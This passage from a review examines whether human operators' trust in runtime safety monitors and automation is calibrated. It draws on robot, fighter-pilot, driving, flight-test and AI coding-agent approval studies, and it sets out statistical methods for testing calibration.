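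Every participant saw four versions of the robot. It either followed their preference or ignored it, and either explained its moves or did not. The explanations compared the chosen move with what would have happened otherwise. After the trials, participants rated on seven-point scales how well they understood the robot's movements, how well they could tell what it would do next, and how much it behaved as they expected. The researchers combined these ratings into a transparency score.

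Explanations alone did not score significantly higher than no explanations. The robot that both followed preferences and explained itself scored higher than each of the other three, and participants felt safer and more comfortable with it. They rated it more reliable than the robot that did neither. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that an explanation from a robot that ignores a person's wishes may make the person feel disregarded.

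The study shows that an explanation's effect depends on the behaviour it accompanies. It can't show whether the explanations improved calibration, because participants rated how predictable the robot was but never had to predict its next move. The preferences also affected how well the robot learned, since going clockwise or north helped it reach the goal, while going anticlockwise or south slowed it down. A person who asked for the anticlockwise route could therefore have rated the robot highly even though following that request made it perform worse.

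When one shield enforces both safety and preferences, it might intervene because the robot was about to hit something, or only because the person prefers another route. Unless the display shows which reason applies, people could take a change of route as evidence that the controller is dangerous.

### An interface for air combat

A more ambitious approach is to measure the operator's trust during the task and correct it when it seems wrong. The American company SoarTech set out to build an interface that does this for fighter pilots whose aircraft fly themselves in a dogfight. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021), the company tested a new interface in the first phase of Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA.

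*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a three-part plan. Bodily signals and behaviour, such as taking over the controls, provide a continuous estimate of the pilot's trust. A separate assessor uses the software's record in similar situations to estimate how trustworthy it is. The interface compares the two estimates and gives the pilot a cue if they do not match.

Taylor takes the rule for detecting a mismatch from a 2020 experiment by Okamura and Yamada. Let $P_{\text{auto}}$ be the probability that the automation will succeed, $P_{\text{man}}$ the probability that the person would succeed by hand, and $P_{\text{trust}}$ the person's own estimate of $P_{\text{auto}}$. Then

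$$\text{overtrust: } P_{\text{trust}} > P_{\text{man}} > P_{\text{auto}}, \qquad \text{undertrust: } P_{\text{trust}} < P_{\text{man}} < P_{\text{auto}}.$$

Suppose a pilot would win 60% of fights by hand. If the software would win 40% but the pilot believes it would win 80%, the pilot will wrongly leave it in control, and the interface should intervene. If the software would win 90% and the pilot believes it would win 70%, the pilot trusts it too little but still makes the right choice and needs no cue.

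The rule keeps cues rare, but it would miss some errors that matter with a runtime monitor. A pilot who thinks the same software would win 99% of fights is also right to leave it in control, but may stop watching for the 10% it would lose. A protected system also needs separate comparisons for the monitor and the controller, because the pilot may trust the monitor correctly and the controller too much.

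According to Taylor, Okamura and Yamada tested four kinds of cue, and all of them improved calibration compared with no cue. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had earlier found that a continuously updated display of a system's confidence improved calibration more than information about its overall reliability. The air combat interface drew on both studies.

Its designers put three displays in a virtual-reality headset. One showed whether the software rated its position in the fight as offensive, neutral or defensive, and how that was changing. Another showed the estimated chance of winning within the next 30 seconds. The third showed the direction and strength of the next manoeuvre in advance, with tones and a voice warning if the forces would be high. The displays seem to have been on continuously in the version that pilots evaluated, so the evaluation did not test cues that appear only when a pilot's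 trust is too high or too low.

Pilots found the position display useful, though some wanted it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute, and Taylor concluded that it would be useful only if reliable. The manoeuvre warning was not fully working at the time. These early reactions to a design are not evidence that pilots' trust became more accurate.

Taylor also reports that the software revised its assessments several times a second, too fast for a person to follow, so the designers needed to slow the display. A display that flickers between "offensive" and "defensive" could make reliable software look indecisive. Taylor warns more generally that a poor interface can reduce trust in automation that performs well.

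Smoothing a display also delays it. Suppose the display moves smoothly towards the latest estimate with a time constant of two seconds, and the chance of winning suddenly drops from 75% to 25%. The display will take about 1.4 seconds to reach 50%, and 4.6 seconds to come within five points of 25%. Such a display may be acceptable for a 30-second forecast, but it would be useless for a collision monitor that acts 1.5 seconds before the last safe moment. An alarm for a failed monitor should have no such delay.

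The interface also depends on measuring trust quickly and accurately, which remains difficult. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022) examined whether objective signals could measure trust during a dogfight, but with only nine pilots. If the estimate is wrong, the interface could prompt a suitably cautious pilot to relax.

More recent work in the same programme, Smith and Schnell's *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026), took a different approach by testing a system that helps pilots divide their attention between watching the automation and doing other combat tasks. With the system on, trust and task performance rose and mental workload fell. The better performance is a real benefit, but the higher trust is one only if the pilots had trusted the automation too little before.

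The early accuracy of a confidence display can also have a lasting effect on trust. In Scielzo and Lin's F-16 simulator study, trust seemed to depend on how accurate the confidence scores were at the start of a mission, and it did not change significantly when their accuracy changed later. The evidence is weak because the paper's design table and results section give different accuracies for the scores in two of the four missions. According to the results section, the opening period also covered three of the five recommendations in each mission where accuracy changed, so it would have strongly affected the average anyway. If the effect is real, a display that is wrong in the first few minutes could lose more trust than it later regains, and one that starts well could hide a later decline.

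### What better calibration would look like

An explanation could raise trust without helping people tell good performance from bad. None of these experiments shows this with a runtime monitor, but several show how it could happen. Huber and colleagues improved people's understanding but not their choices, and Angelopoulos and colleagues raised ratings but didn't test whether people could judge the robot better. To detect the problem, researchers need to vary how well the monitor works and see whether trust varies with it.

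In an invented experiment, some people supervise a good monitor that stops 95 of every 100 covered hazards, and others supervise a poor one that stops 60. Each person estimates how many their monitor will stop. The last column shows the average size of the error across the two monitors.

| Display | Estimate for good monitor (truth: 95) | Estimate for poor monitor (truth: 60) | Average estimate | Average error |
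|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 75 | 75 | 17.5 |
| A | 85 | 85 | 85 | 17.5 |
| B | 75 | 40 | 57.5 | 20 |
| C | 90 | 65 | 77.5 | 5 |

Display A raises trust by 10 points and leaves the average error unchanged. It reduces undertrust in the good monitor but increases overtrust in the poor one by the same amount. In a study that used only the good monitor, the error would have fallen by half, from 20 points to 10.

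With display B, people correctly judge the difference between the monitors to be 35 points, but they underrate both by 20 points and might switch off a monitor they should keep. Better discrimination is therefore not enough for calibration, which also requires the right level of trust.

Only display C raises trust in the good monitor, lowers trust in the poor one and brings each estimate close to the truth. Average trust hardly changes, so a researcher looking for a rise in trust would probably discard display C in favour of display A.

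Operators' behavior should show the same pattern. A useful health display would lead them to take over from the machine when the monitor fails, but not while the monitor is working. A useful coverage display would lead them to watch more closely only for hazards the monitor doesn't cover.

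## Whether experience corrects misplaced trust

An operator without a good display can still learn from experience. Supporters of runtime monitors expect that to be enough, because someone who works with a monitor for months will find out when it helps and when it gets in the way. The F-16 test pilots fit this expectation, since most remembered trusting Auto GCAS too little at first and close to the right amount later.

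Critics reply that experience corrects undertrust far more easily than overtrust. Needless interventions can be frequent, so operators soon learn about them, but a good monitor fails so rarely that most operators may never see a failure.

### What a run of successes can tell an operator

Suppose a monitor fails in 2% of the cases where an intervention is needed, and failures are independent. An operator who sees ten such cases has a $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$ chance of seeing no failures.

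If a monitor fails in 2% of cases and 100 operators each see ten cases, about 82 operators would see no failures, 17 would see one, and one or two would see more. Those who saw none might conclude that the monitor never fails. Those who saw one might conclude that it fails 10% of the time, five times the true rate. The average across the group would be about right, but no operator would observe a 2% failure rate in ten cases.

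Ten successes also do little to distinguish a good monitor from a mediocre one. If an operator initially considers failure rates of 2% and 10% equally likely, then after ten successes there is still a 30% chance that the monitor's failure rate is 10%.

Statisticians have a shortcut for longer records, called the rule of three. After $n$ independent successes and no failures, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

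$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 successes, the monitor could still fail about 1% of the times it is needed. If it is needed once a week, an operator would take almost six years to see 300 successes.

A record of successful interventions supports trust only in similar conditions. Three hundred successes in open water are weak evidence that a filter will work in crowded water, where it may find no solution. The operator also has to know which interventions were needed. Otherwise, the operator will count needless ones as successes and think the record is longer than it is.

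An organisation can learn much faster than its individual operators. If 1,000 operators each see ten needed interventions, together they will see about 200 failures. An operator who hears about those failures has far better evidence than one who relies on personal experience.

### What drivers learn on the road

Car owners face a similar problem with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down for vehicles ahead. It is a primary controller, not a monitor, but it also has limits that drivers may not encounter for a long time.

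*An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) followed 39 people who had just bought their first car with the system. The owners took the same knowledge test six times over about six months. One question, for example, was whether the system reacts to a traffic cone in the road (it does not). Scores improved, mainly because owners learned more about the system's limitations, which supports the view that people learn limits through use.

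The scores did not predict how owners responded when the system reached its limits in a driving simulator at the end of the study. Nine owners missed that session because of the pandemic, so the researchers could easily have failed to detect a real relationship. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Fact Sheet Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) reports a link between understanding and performance when these results are combined with those of an earlier study.

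An experiment by Beggiato and colleagues (2015), which Carney and colleagues summarise, gives the critics more support. Fifteen drivers new to adaptive cruise control drove the same route ten times over two months. Their understanding improved steeply during the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, at roughly 115 miles. They seemed less aware of limitations they had not encountered, and more driving on the same route evidently did little to change that.

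Attention can decline over the same period. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, studied 29 drivers for four weeks. The drivers' cars had Volvo's Pilot Assist, which combines adaptive cruise control with continuous steering to keep the car in its lane. The researchers looked for moments when drivers had both hands off the wheel or were doing something that took their eyes and hands away from driving.

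In two groups of ten drivers, the odds of such behaviour with Pilot Assist were higher in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group, of nine drivers, showed a high level of it throughout. Reagan and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have adapted sooner because they spent so much time in conditions where the system works well.

The Pilot Assist study is only indirect evidence about monitors. Pilot Assist does part of the driving, whereas someone whose car has only a monitor still has to steer. Drivers using Pilot Assist are more like people supervising an autonomous vehicle that also has a monitor. The researchers also measured distraction, not trust, and drivers may look away because they are bored. If the finding does apply to monitored systems, operators may be watching least closely when the first failure occurs.

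### Two hundred hours of flight tests

Tests of the optionally piloted aircraft give more detail about trust during long use. Ribbit, a Canadian company, equipped the two-seat light aeroplane to taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. A pilot could supervise from the cockpit or from the ground. Two test pilots and three test engineers later used the roughly 200 hours of test data to reconstruct how much they had trusted the aircraft.

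They also estimated a trust threshold, the level of trust they needed to leave the software in control. In the model the researchers used, a person intervenes when the threshold rises above their trust. This can happen even if trust has not changed, as when the impatient pilot took over during taxiing.

Trust grew most clearly in cruise, where the software consistently held its course more precisely and gave a smoother ride than the test pilot. Trust rose slowly to a higher level, and the participants' earlier experience with ordinary autopilots probably helped.

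The threshold changed more during take-off and landing. It rose as the aircraft gathered speed, and the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the software. It rose faster during landing, when it peaked. A sudden nose-down movement just after lift-off caused distrust even when it was safe.

Knowing that the software had finer control did not always make pilots trust it more than themselves. Some tests required rapid oscillations to measure how the aircraft responded, and pilots tolerated larger and faster oscillations when they were flying than when the software was.

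*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* describes normal flights, so it shows how trust grows while things go well, but not whether trust falls by the right amount after a serious failure. Even if the software had flown all 200 hours without a serious failure, its failure rate could still be as high as one every 67 hours, by the rule of three at 95% confidence.

Five people who tested the aircraft professionally can't represent operators in general. Five of the seven people who wrote the study worked for Ribbit. The participants also inferred their past trust partly from when the pilot had disengaged the software, so the trust curves cannot independently confirm that low trust caused the disengagements. The study did not test a runtime monitor. It is most useful as a source of hypotheses, particularly that researchers should measure trust separately for each phase of flight.

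### A model in which bad performance counts for more

A single failure may change trust more than a single success does. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) built this possibility into a mathematical model and fitted the model to data from 51 volunteers.

Each volunteer supervised a formation of simulated robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres across. The volunteer could adjust the formation's width. A wider formation searched faster but was less likely to confirm a survivor. Volunteers also did subtraction problems and reported each rise or fall in their trust, in steps of five percentage points. The researchers fitted the model to one session and tested it on another.

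In simplified form, the model predicts trust $T$ at the next time step from present trust and performance $P$:

$$T_{k+1} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{bad}}\,T_k + b_{\text{bad}}\,P_k + g_{\text{bad}} & \text{if } P_k < 0,\\ a_{\text{good}}\,T_k + b_{\text{good}}\,P_k + g_{\text{good}} & \text{if } P_k \ge 0. \end{cases}$$

Performance is the recent rate of finding survivors minus a benchmark based on the whole search so far. It is negative when the robots are doing worse than expected. The coefficient $a$ sets how much of the present trust persists, $b$ sets the reaction to performance, and $g$ is a constant. Additional rules keep trust between 0% and 100%.

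Separate coefficients in the two lines allow trust to fall faster than it recovers. An ordinary linear model would use the same coefficients in both, so a bad spell and an equally large good spell would have equal and opposite effects. In the largest group of volunteers, $b$ was 24.2 for bad performance and 8.9 for good performance, so a shortfall had about 2.7 times the immediate effect of an equally large surplus.

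The model's information about the search arrives only at certain events. The robots send a new status $y$ when it differs enough from the last one sent:

$$|y_k - y_{\text{last}}| > \delta.$$

The actual threshold $\delta$ varies with the status. The trust equation still updates at every step, using the last status sent until a new one arrives. The researchers likewise ignored small adjustments when recording changes to the formation. This approach reflects how supervisors work, receiving occasional messages and giving occasional commands. It also avoids constantly asking volunteers about their trust, although the simulation paused if a volunteer had reported nothing for 45 seconds.

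Williams and colleagues used $a$ to sort the volunteers into three groups, which they called ambivalent (59.2%), pessimistic (32.6%) and optimistic (about 8%). These shares correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, so two volunteers seem to be missing. In the pessimistic group, trust moved towards its resting level about four times as fast during bad performance as during good performance.

The labels are less clear than they sound. The pessimistic group's $b$ was negative in both lines, which on its own would mean that better performance lowered trust. The group models had smaller worst-case errors than a single model for everyone, but the largest error among four people will usually be smaller than the largest among 49.

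If people respond to monitors as the largest group did to the robots, a visible failure would lower trust sharply. That might protect the operators who see one, or push their trust too low. It would not help the 82 in 100 who have seen only successes. A monitor that fails silently would also send no new status, so nothing would prompt the operator or the model to change. The experiment had no monitor and put nobody at risk, so the size of any effect is unknown.

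### How users of software agents change their supervision

Software agents provide much larger samples. Claude Code is a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic in which an AI model edits files and runs commands. By default, it originally asked users to approve each action, but they could turn on automatic approval instead.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

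Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The increase in interruptions counts against simple complacency. But a user who no longer approves each action has to interrupt to stop one, so interruptions could rise even if attention fell. Users who found the tool untrustworthy may also have left before reaching 750 sessions. The figures do not show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

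Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did programming work and received one approval request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Seeing many harmless requests evidently taught testers to approve the next one.

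The company was promoting an alternative called auto mode, in which a classifier acts as a runtime monitor, checking each action and blocking those it labels dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and missed 116. The testers had rejected only six of those 116 (about 5%), so they would have been a poor backup for the monitor.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Their approvals may also reflect habit more than trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether developers who grant agents more autonomy approve individual actions more carefully.

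### Repairing trust or having enough for the task

Participants in the Georgia Tech simulator study who saw the filter fail said they trusted it less afterwards. Much research on robots treats such a loss of trust as damage to repair, and tests whether a robot can regain trust by apologising, denying fault, explaining itself or promising to do better.

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) cites a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert that found no method of repairing trust consistently better than the others. Apologies worked better soon after the failure, and explanations worked less well when the failure was severe.

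Webb and Hunt propose aiming for enough trust for the task, which they call satisficing. The level of trust a task requires can change even when people's actual trust does not, much as the test pilots' threshold rose before landing. When trust is too low, a robot could try to raise it, or hand more control to a person so that the task requires less trust in the robot. It could also warn people about its limits when they trust it too much.

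In a hypothetical example, trust, trustworthiness and the trust a task requires are all measured on a scale from 0 to 100. A drone monitor's trustworthiness is 50 near cables, the operator's trust is 80, and the inspection requires 70. The monitor misses a cable, and the operator's trust falls to 45. A successful apology would return it to 80, which is enough for the inspection but again 30 points too high. If the operator instead steered by hand near cables, the task might require only 40. The operator's trust of 45 would then be sufficient and close to the monitor's trustworthiness.

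Repairing trust therefore makes sense if it has fallen too far or if engineers have fixed the fault. Otherwise, repair may restore the overtrust that the failure had just corrected. Trust can also be sufficient without being calibrated, as the operator's original 80 was. The proposal requires sound estimates of both the person's trust and the machine's capability, and capability is hard to estimate when failures are rare.

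Measuring trust during a mission is also at an early stage. In an experiment with 22 people who each worked with two robots, Webb, Hunt and their colleagues found that changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. In some missions, the researchers deliberately interrupted communication with the robots. One participant complained, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." The full framework for managing trust is still a proposal.

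### Training with staged failures

Trainers can simulate monitor failures instead of waiting for them to happen. They can freeze a sensor, create constraints that no command satisfies, or introduce a hazard outside the monitor's coverage, and an operator could experience all three in an afternoon.

The closest evidence again comes from adaptive cruise control. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (2023) describes an experiment with 16 drivers who had never used the system. Each driver completed four simulator sessions about a week apart, with five test situations per session. One group faced only routine situations, such as slow vehicles ahead, while the other also faced rare ones, such as a vehicle straddling two lanes.

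Drivers who encountered rare situations understood the system better after every session than the other drivers did. The others needed all four sessions to reach the level the first group reached after one. With so few drivers, some of the difference may be due to chance. Better knowledge also does not guarantee a better response on the road. But the result fits the earlier finding that drivers were less aware of limitations they had not encountered.

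Practice may also improve how people check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), programmers reviewed software agents' work that contained defects with no obvious signs. In the second round, they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. An operator who has seen a filter fail in crowded water might similarly learn to check when ships converge instead of watching the aircraft constantly.

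Staged failures can mislead operators about how often a monitor fails. If it fails to intervene in 4 of the 20 training cases where it should, operators may expect a 20% failure rate when the true rate is 2%, and may start overriding a monitor they should leave alone. Trainers would need to tell operators the best estimate of the real rate and explain that the session deliberately included extra failures.

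Training could also be better at correcting beliefs than at sustaining attention. An operator who knows exactly how a monitor fails may still stop watching when other work is pressing, and the review of complacency found that simple practice did not prevent this. Trainers should include cases in which the monitor does nothing and the operator has to act, because demonstrating only successful rescues may encourage the boldness that Smiley and Rochford saw in drivers who had practised with anti-lock brakes.

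## How to test whether trust is calibrated

Calibration is a relation between trust and performance, so a test has to measure both under the same conditions. An operator's rating of 5.5 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire could be too high if the monitor stops 60% of the hazards it covers and too low if it stops 99.9%. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still relies on a single general self-report of trust, and that studies measure calibration in such different ways that their results are often hard to compare.

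### Comparing expectations with performance

A seven-point rating and a success rate have no common unit, so researchers cannot subtract one from the other. They can instead ask the operator to predict how often the system will succeed. If the operator expects success in a share $e$ of cases under some condition, and the system actually succeeds in a share $s$ of them, the gap is

$$g = e - s.$$

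A positive gap (expected minus actual success rate) indicates overtrust, and a negative one indicates undertrust. Suppose a ship-avoidance filter succeeds in 99% of encounters in open water and 70% in crowded water, and an operator expects 95% in both. The gap is −4 percentage points in open water and +25 in crowded water. If a tenth of encounters happen in crowded water, the overall success rate is 96.1%, and the overall gap is only −1.1 points. Testers therefore need to report the gap for each condition.

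Testers can only estimate the filter's success rate. If it succeeds in 14 of 20 staged encounters, its true rate could plausibly be between about 48% and 85%, so an operator who expected 80% may have been right. If it never fails in n encounters, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n (the rule of three).

Testers need at least two versions of the monitor, one better than the other, because trust can match a single version's performance by accident. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), automation researchers consider trust calibrated when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it, and they typically test this by varying trustworthiness and measuring reliance.

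### Counting both kinds of error

To judge reliance, researchers first have to classify each situation. A situation is adequate if the protected system would come through it safely without the operator's help, and inadequate if it would not. The two error rates are then

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{inadequate situations left to the system}}{\text{all inadequate situations}},$$

$$\text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{adequate situations the operator took over}}{\text{all adequate situations}}.$$

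These follow the definitions for AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), where over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) says that appropriate reliance requires avoiding both. Some researchers add the two measures, some take their ratio, and others report them separately. Adding them loses information relevant to safety. An operator with 30% over-reliance and 10% under-reliance has the same total as one with the figures reversed, but the first is far more likely to let an aircraft crash.

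Studies of advice often ask people for their own answer first, then show them the machine's answer and let them change their mind. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for this design. The simplest is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the machine's. Two others look only at cases where the person and the machine disagreed at first and one of them was right:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected by switching to the machine's}}{\text{all wrong first answers when the machine was right}},$$

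$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept}}{\text{all right first answers when the machine was wrong}}.$$

Someone who accepts all advice gets a perfect score for agreement fraction and relative AI reliance, but zero for relative self-reliance. An evaluator who measures only the agreement fraction could therefore mistake blind obedience for well-earned trust.

A runtime monitor acts without waiting for the operator's answer, so researchers would have to adapt the method. They could pause a simulation as the machine approaches a hazard and ask whether the operator would take over. They would also have to pause it at harmless moments so that a pause doesn't signal a hazard.

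Trust ratings and behaviour can lead to different conclusions. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), drivers' trust ratings varied with the automated car's accuracy. Accuracy had no significant overall effect on their agreement with the car's decisions, but that agreement did depend on whether the experiment had first induced overtrust or undertrust. A researcher with only the ratings would have concluded that drivers were adjusting to the car's performance, though their decisions showed little sign of it.

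### When reliance rises but discrimination falls

Signal detection theory separates how well a person tells two kinds of situation apart from how readily the person chooses one response. Let $H$ be the share of adequate situations in which the operator relies on the system, and $F$ the share of inadequate ones. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.8) \approx 0.84$. Sensitivity $d'$ and the criterion $c$ are

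$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a negative $c$ means a bias towards relying. In an invented study, operators supervise a drone with and without a monitor:

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance in adequate situations ($H$) | 80% | 95% |
| Reliance in inadequate situations ($F$) | 20% | 60% |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 1.68 | 1.39 |
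| Criterion ($c$) | 0 | −0.95 |

With the monitor, operators rely on the drone more in both kinds of situation but are worse at telling them apart. If half the situations are adequate, overall reliance rises from 50% to 77.5%, which a researcher might report as a gain in trust.

The share of correct decisions can be misleading in the same way. If 90% of situations are adequate, that share rises from 80% to 89.5% even though discrimination has fallen, because the operators now make fewer mistakes in the common situations and more in the rare ones.

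Researchers should still report the two error rates alongside $d'$, partly because $d'$ is hard to estimate. They would need roughly 940 decisions of each kind in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 1.68 to 1.39, and more if each operator's decisions resemble one another. About two dozen independent decisions per condition would be enough to detect the rise in over-reliance from 20% to 60%, because that change is so large.

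### Including costs and the monitor's benefit

The table doesn't show whether the operators are better off with the monitor, because the monitor also changes how many situations are inadequate. Suppose that 20 of every 100 situations are inadequate without the monitor and 4 are inadequate with it.

Without the monitor, operators wrongly rely on the drone in 4 of the 20 situations where they should take over (20%), and needlessly take over in 16 of the other 80 (20%). With the monitor, they should take over in only 4 situations. They wrongly rely on the drone in 2.4 of these (60%) and needlessly take over in 4.8 of the other 96 (5%). Both errors become less common, but if operators had kept their original over-reliance rate of 20%, the dangerous error of wrongly relying on the drone would have fallen by 3.2 cases, to 0.8, which is twice the actual fall of 1.6.

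As in the earlier model of when to check, whether a strong bias towards relying is reasonable depends on the stakes. Let $p$ be the share of situations that are inadequate, and let $C_o$ and $C_u$ be the costs of one over-reliance error and one under-reliance error. If the operator's evidence follows bell curves of equal width in the two kinds of situation, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

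$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\!\left(\frac{p\,C_o}{(1-p)\,C_u}\right).$$

With $p = 0.04$ and $d' = 1.39$, the operators' criterion of −0.95 is best if wrongly relying on the drone is about 6.4 times as bad as needlessly taking over. If it is 4 times as bad, they should rely on the drone even more. If it is 100 times as bad, the best criterion is about +1.03, and they rely on the drone far too much.

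*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) makes this kind of comparison for people aided by an alarm. It compares the criterion they use to the best one, and the combined sensitivity of person and alarm to the highest possible. If people ignore a good alarm, the combined sensitivity stays close to what they would achieve alone.

The Patriot missile defence system shows how much the severity of an error can matter. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) reports that Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in the 2003 Iraq war but also shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Both times, the operators had time to examine the radar tracks and stop the engagement, but they had been trained to trust the system rather than question unusual information. Allied aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties,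 so two mistakes would barely change an overall accuracy figure.

Patriot's pre-war tests against aircraft included a few intercepts, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. Many sorties in the war had features absent from those tests. Even if operators' trust had matched the test record perfectly, it might have been much too high for the war.

### An experiment to separate the three views

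To find out whether monitors justify trust, reduce it or inflate it, researchers need to vary the monitor independently of what operators believe about it. In a simulator, some participants would have a working monitor and others would not, and half of each group would be told that they had one.

Comparing people who hold the same belief but have different equipment shows the effect of the monitor itself, through the interventions they experience and the accidents it prevents, while comparing people with the same equipment but different beliefs shows the effect of feeling protected. Mazzae and colleagues did part of this on the road by disabling anti-lock brakes and hiding every sign of them. Concealing a monitor would be harder because participants would notice abrupt interventions, so researchers would need a filter gentle enough to go unnoticed. They would also have to reveal any deception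 afterwards.

The researchers would also vary the monitor's false alarm rate, miss rate and coverage among participants whose monitor works. They could plan the errors as in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), where the experimenters chose values of $d'$ and $c$ for an automated threat detector and used them to calculate how many hits, misses and false alarms participants would see. At the lowest of five reliability levels, the detector caught 8 of 10 threats and raised 36 false alarms in 90 harmless cases. With a monitor, changing $c$ would trade false alarms for misses, while raising $d'$ would allow fewer of both.

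The session would include staged failures, like those suggested for training, after error-free runs of different lengths. Participants would predict the performance of the controller and the monitor separately for each hazard. The software would log when they checked the machine, what they commanded and when they took over. The three views predict different results:

| Change | If monitors justify trust | If interventions reduce trust | If monitors inflate trust |
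|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers add a precise monitor and explain it | Reliance rises for covered hazards only | Reliance rises little or falls | Reliance rises for all hazards |
| The monitor gives more false alarms | Trust in the monitor falls by about as much as its precision does | Trust falls further, and more people switch the monitor off | Reliance changes little |
| Coverage shrinks, and participants know it | People check more for the hazards no longer covered | People make little distinction between hazards | People go on neglecting the hazards no longer covered |

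More than one view could be right. For example, people might judge the monitor correctly on the hazards it covers but expect too much of it on other hazards.

Varying knowledge, false alarms, misses and coverage at two levels each gives 16 groups with a working monitor. Each factor's average effect is tested by comparing one half of the whole sample with the other, so 128 people, eight per group, would be enough to detect an effect of half a standard deviation. Putting 64 people in every group would take 1,024 and isn't needed for this test. Testing whether one factor changes another's effect by half a standard deviation would take about four times as many people as the 128.

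A smaller study could come first. *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a handbook for Air Force flight testers, recommends starting with a rough test of many factors, then concentrating on those that seem to matter. The method would suit this experiment too.

Two studies with real safety filters cover parts of the design, but neither can separate the three views. Oh and colleagues compared two filters with no filter, but they told every participant that an AI might help, and they did not vary coverage or deliberately cause failures. Agbeyibor and colleagues changed the route planner along with the filter, and their filter's failures were unplanned.

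A good result in a simulator might not carry over to real use. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, describes AI systems that helped doctors identify cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in ordinary practice. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Simulator participants may likewise supervise a monitor more carefully than they would on an ordinary shift.

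### How test organisations approach trust

Different people need to trust a system for different purposes, so military testers cannot just aim for as much trust as possible. Tate, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, argues that a commander needs assurance, meaning enough justified confidence to authorise the system's use. An operator needs to rely on it appropriately. Good test results may satisfy the commander, but the operator also needs training and a suitable interface.

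Tate defines a trustworthy system as one that can be depended on to do its job, to avoid doing undesirable things, and to be used correctly by the people meant to work with it. This definition covers more than technical performance, so a collision monitor that works perfectly would still fail the last condition if pilots routinely switched it off.

Reassurance that has nothing to do with performance can raise trust without any change in the system, so testers should keep it out of a calibration study or give it equally to every group. For example, when American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it publicised that the first flight carried the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate points out that this would not matter to a regulator but might influence the public.

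Livermore and Leonard suggest that trust may be the most important human factor in whether an autonomous task succeeds. They also suggest grading autonomous software much as instructors grade trainee pilots, in areas such as safety, decision-making and risk management. A "dangerous" grade in any area would end the test event. Several expert grades could measure trustworthiness better than a single success rate, and testers could compare the grades with operators' expectations. But the experts may overlook the same things the operators do, especially about a monitor that rarely acts.

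Razin and Alexander's newer advice is closer to a calibration test. They recommend combining questionnaires with behavioural measures, testing systems with the people who will operate them, and repeating the tests as software and tactics change. They add that testers should measure both trust and trustworthiness, whereas vendors have an interest in maximising trust.

In the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels, Hobbs and colleagues rate technical readiness and trust on separate scales from 1 to 9, and associate high trust in an unready system with overconfidence. On the trust scale, the system's performance must be acceptable and understandable first to its designer, then to a tester, and from level 5 to an operator. Level 8 requires operators to see the system under varied conditions, including some known to cause errors. Level 9 requires the whole community of operators to accept and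 understand its performance.

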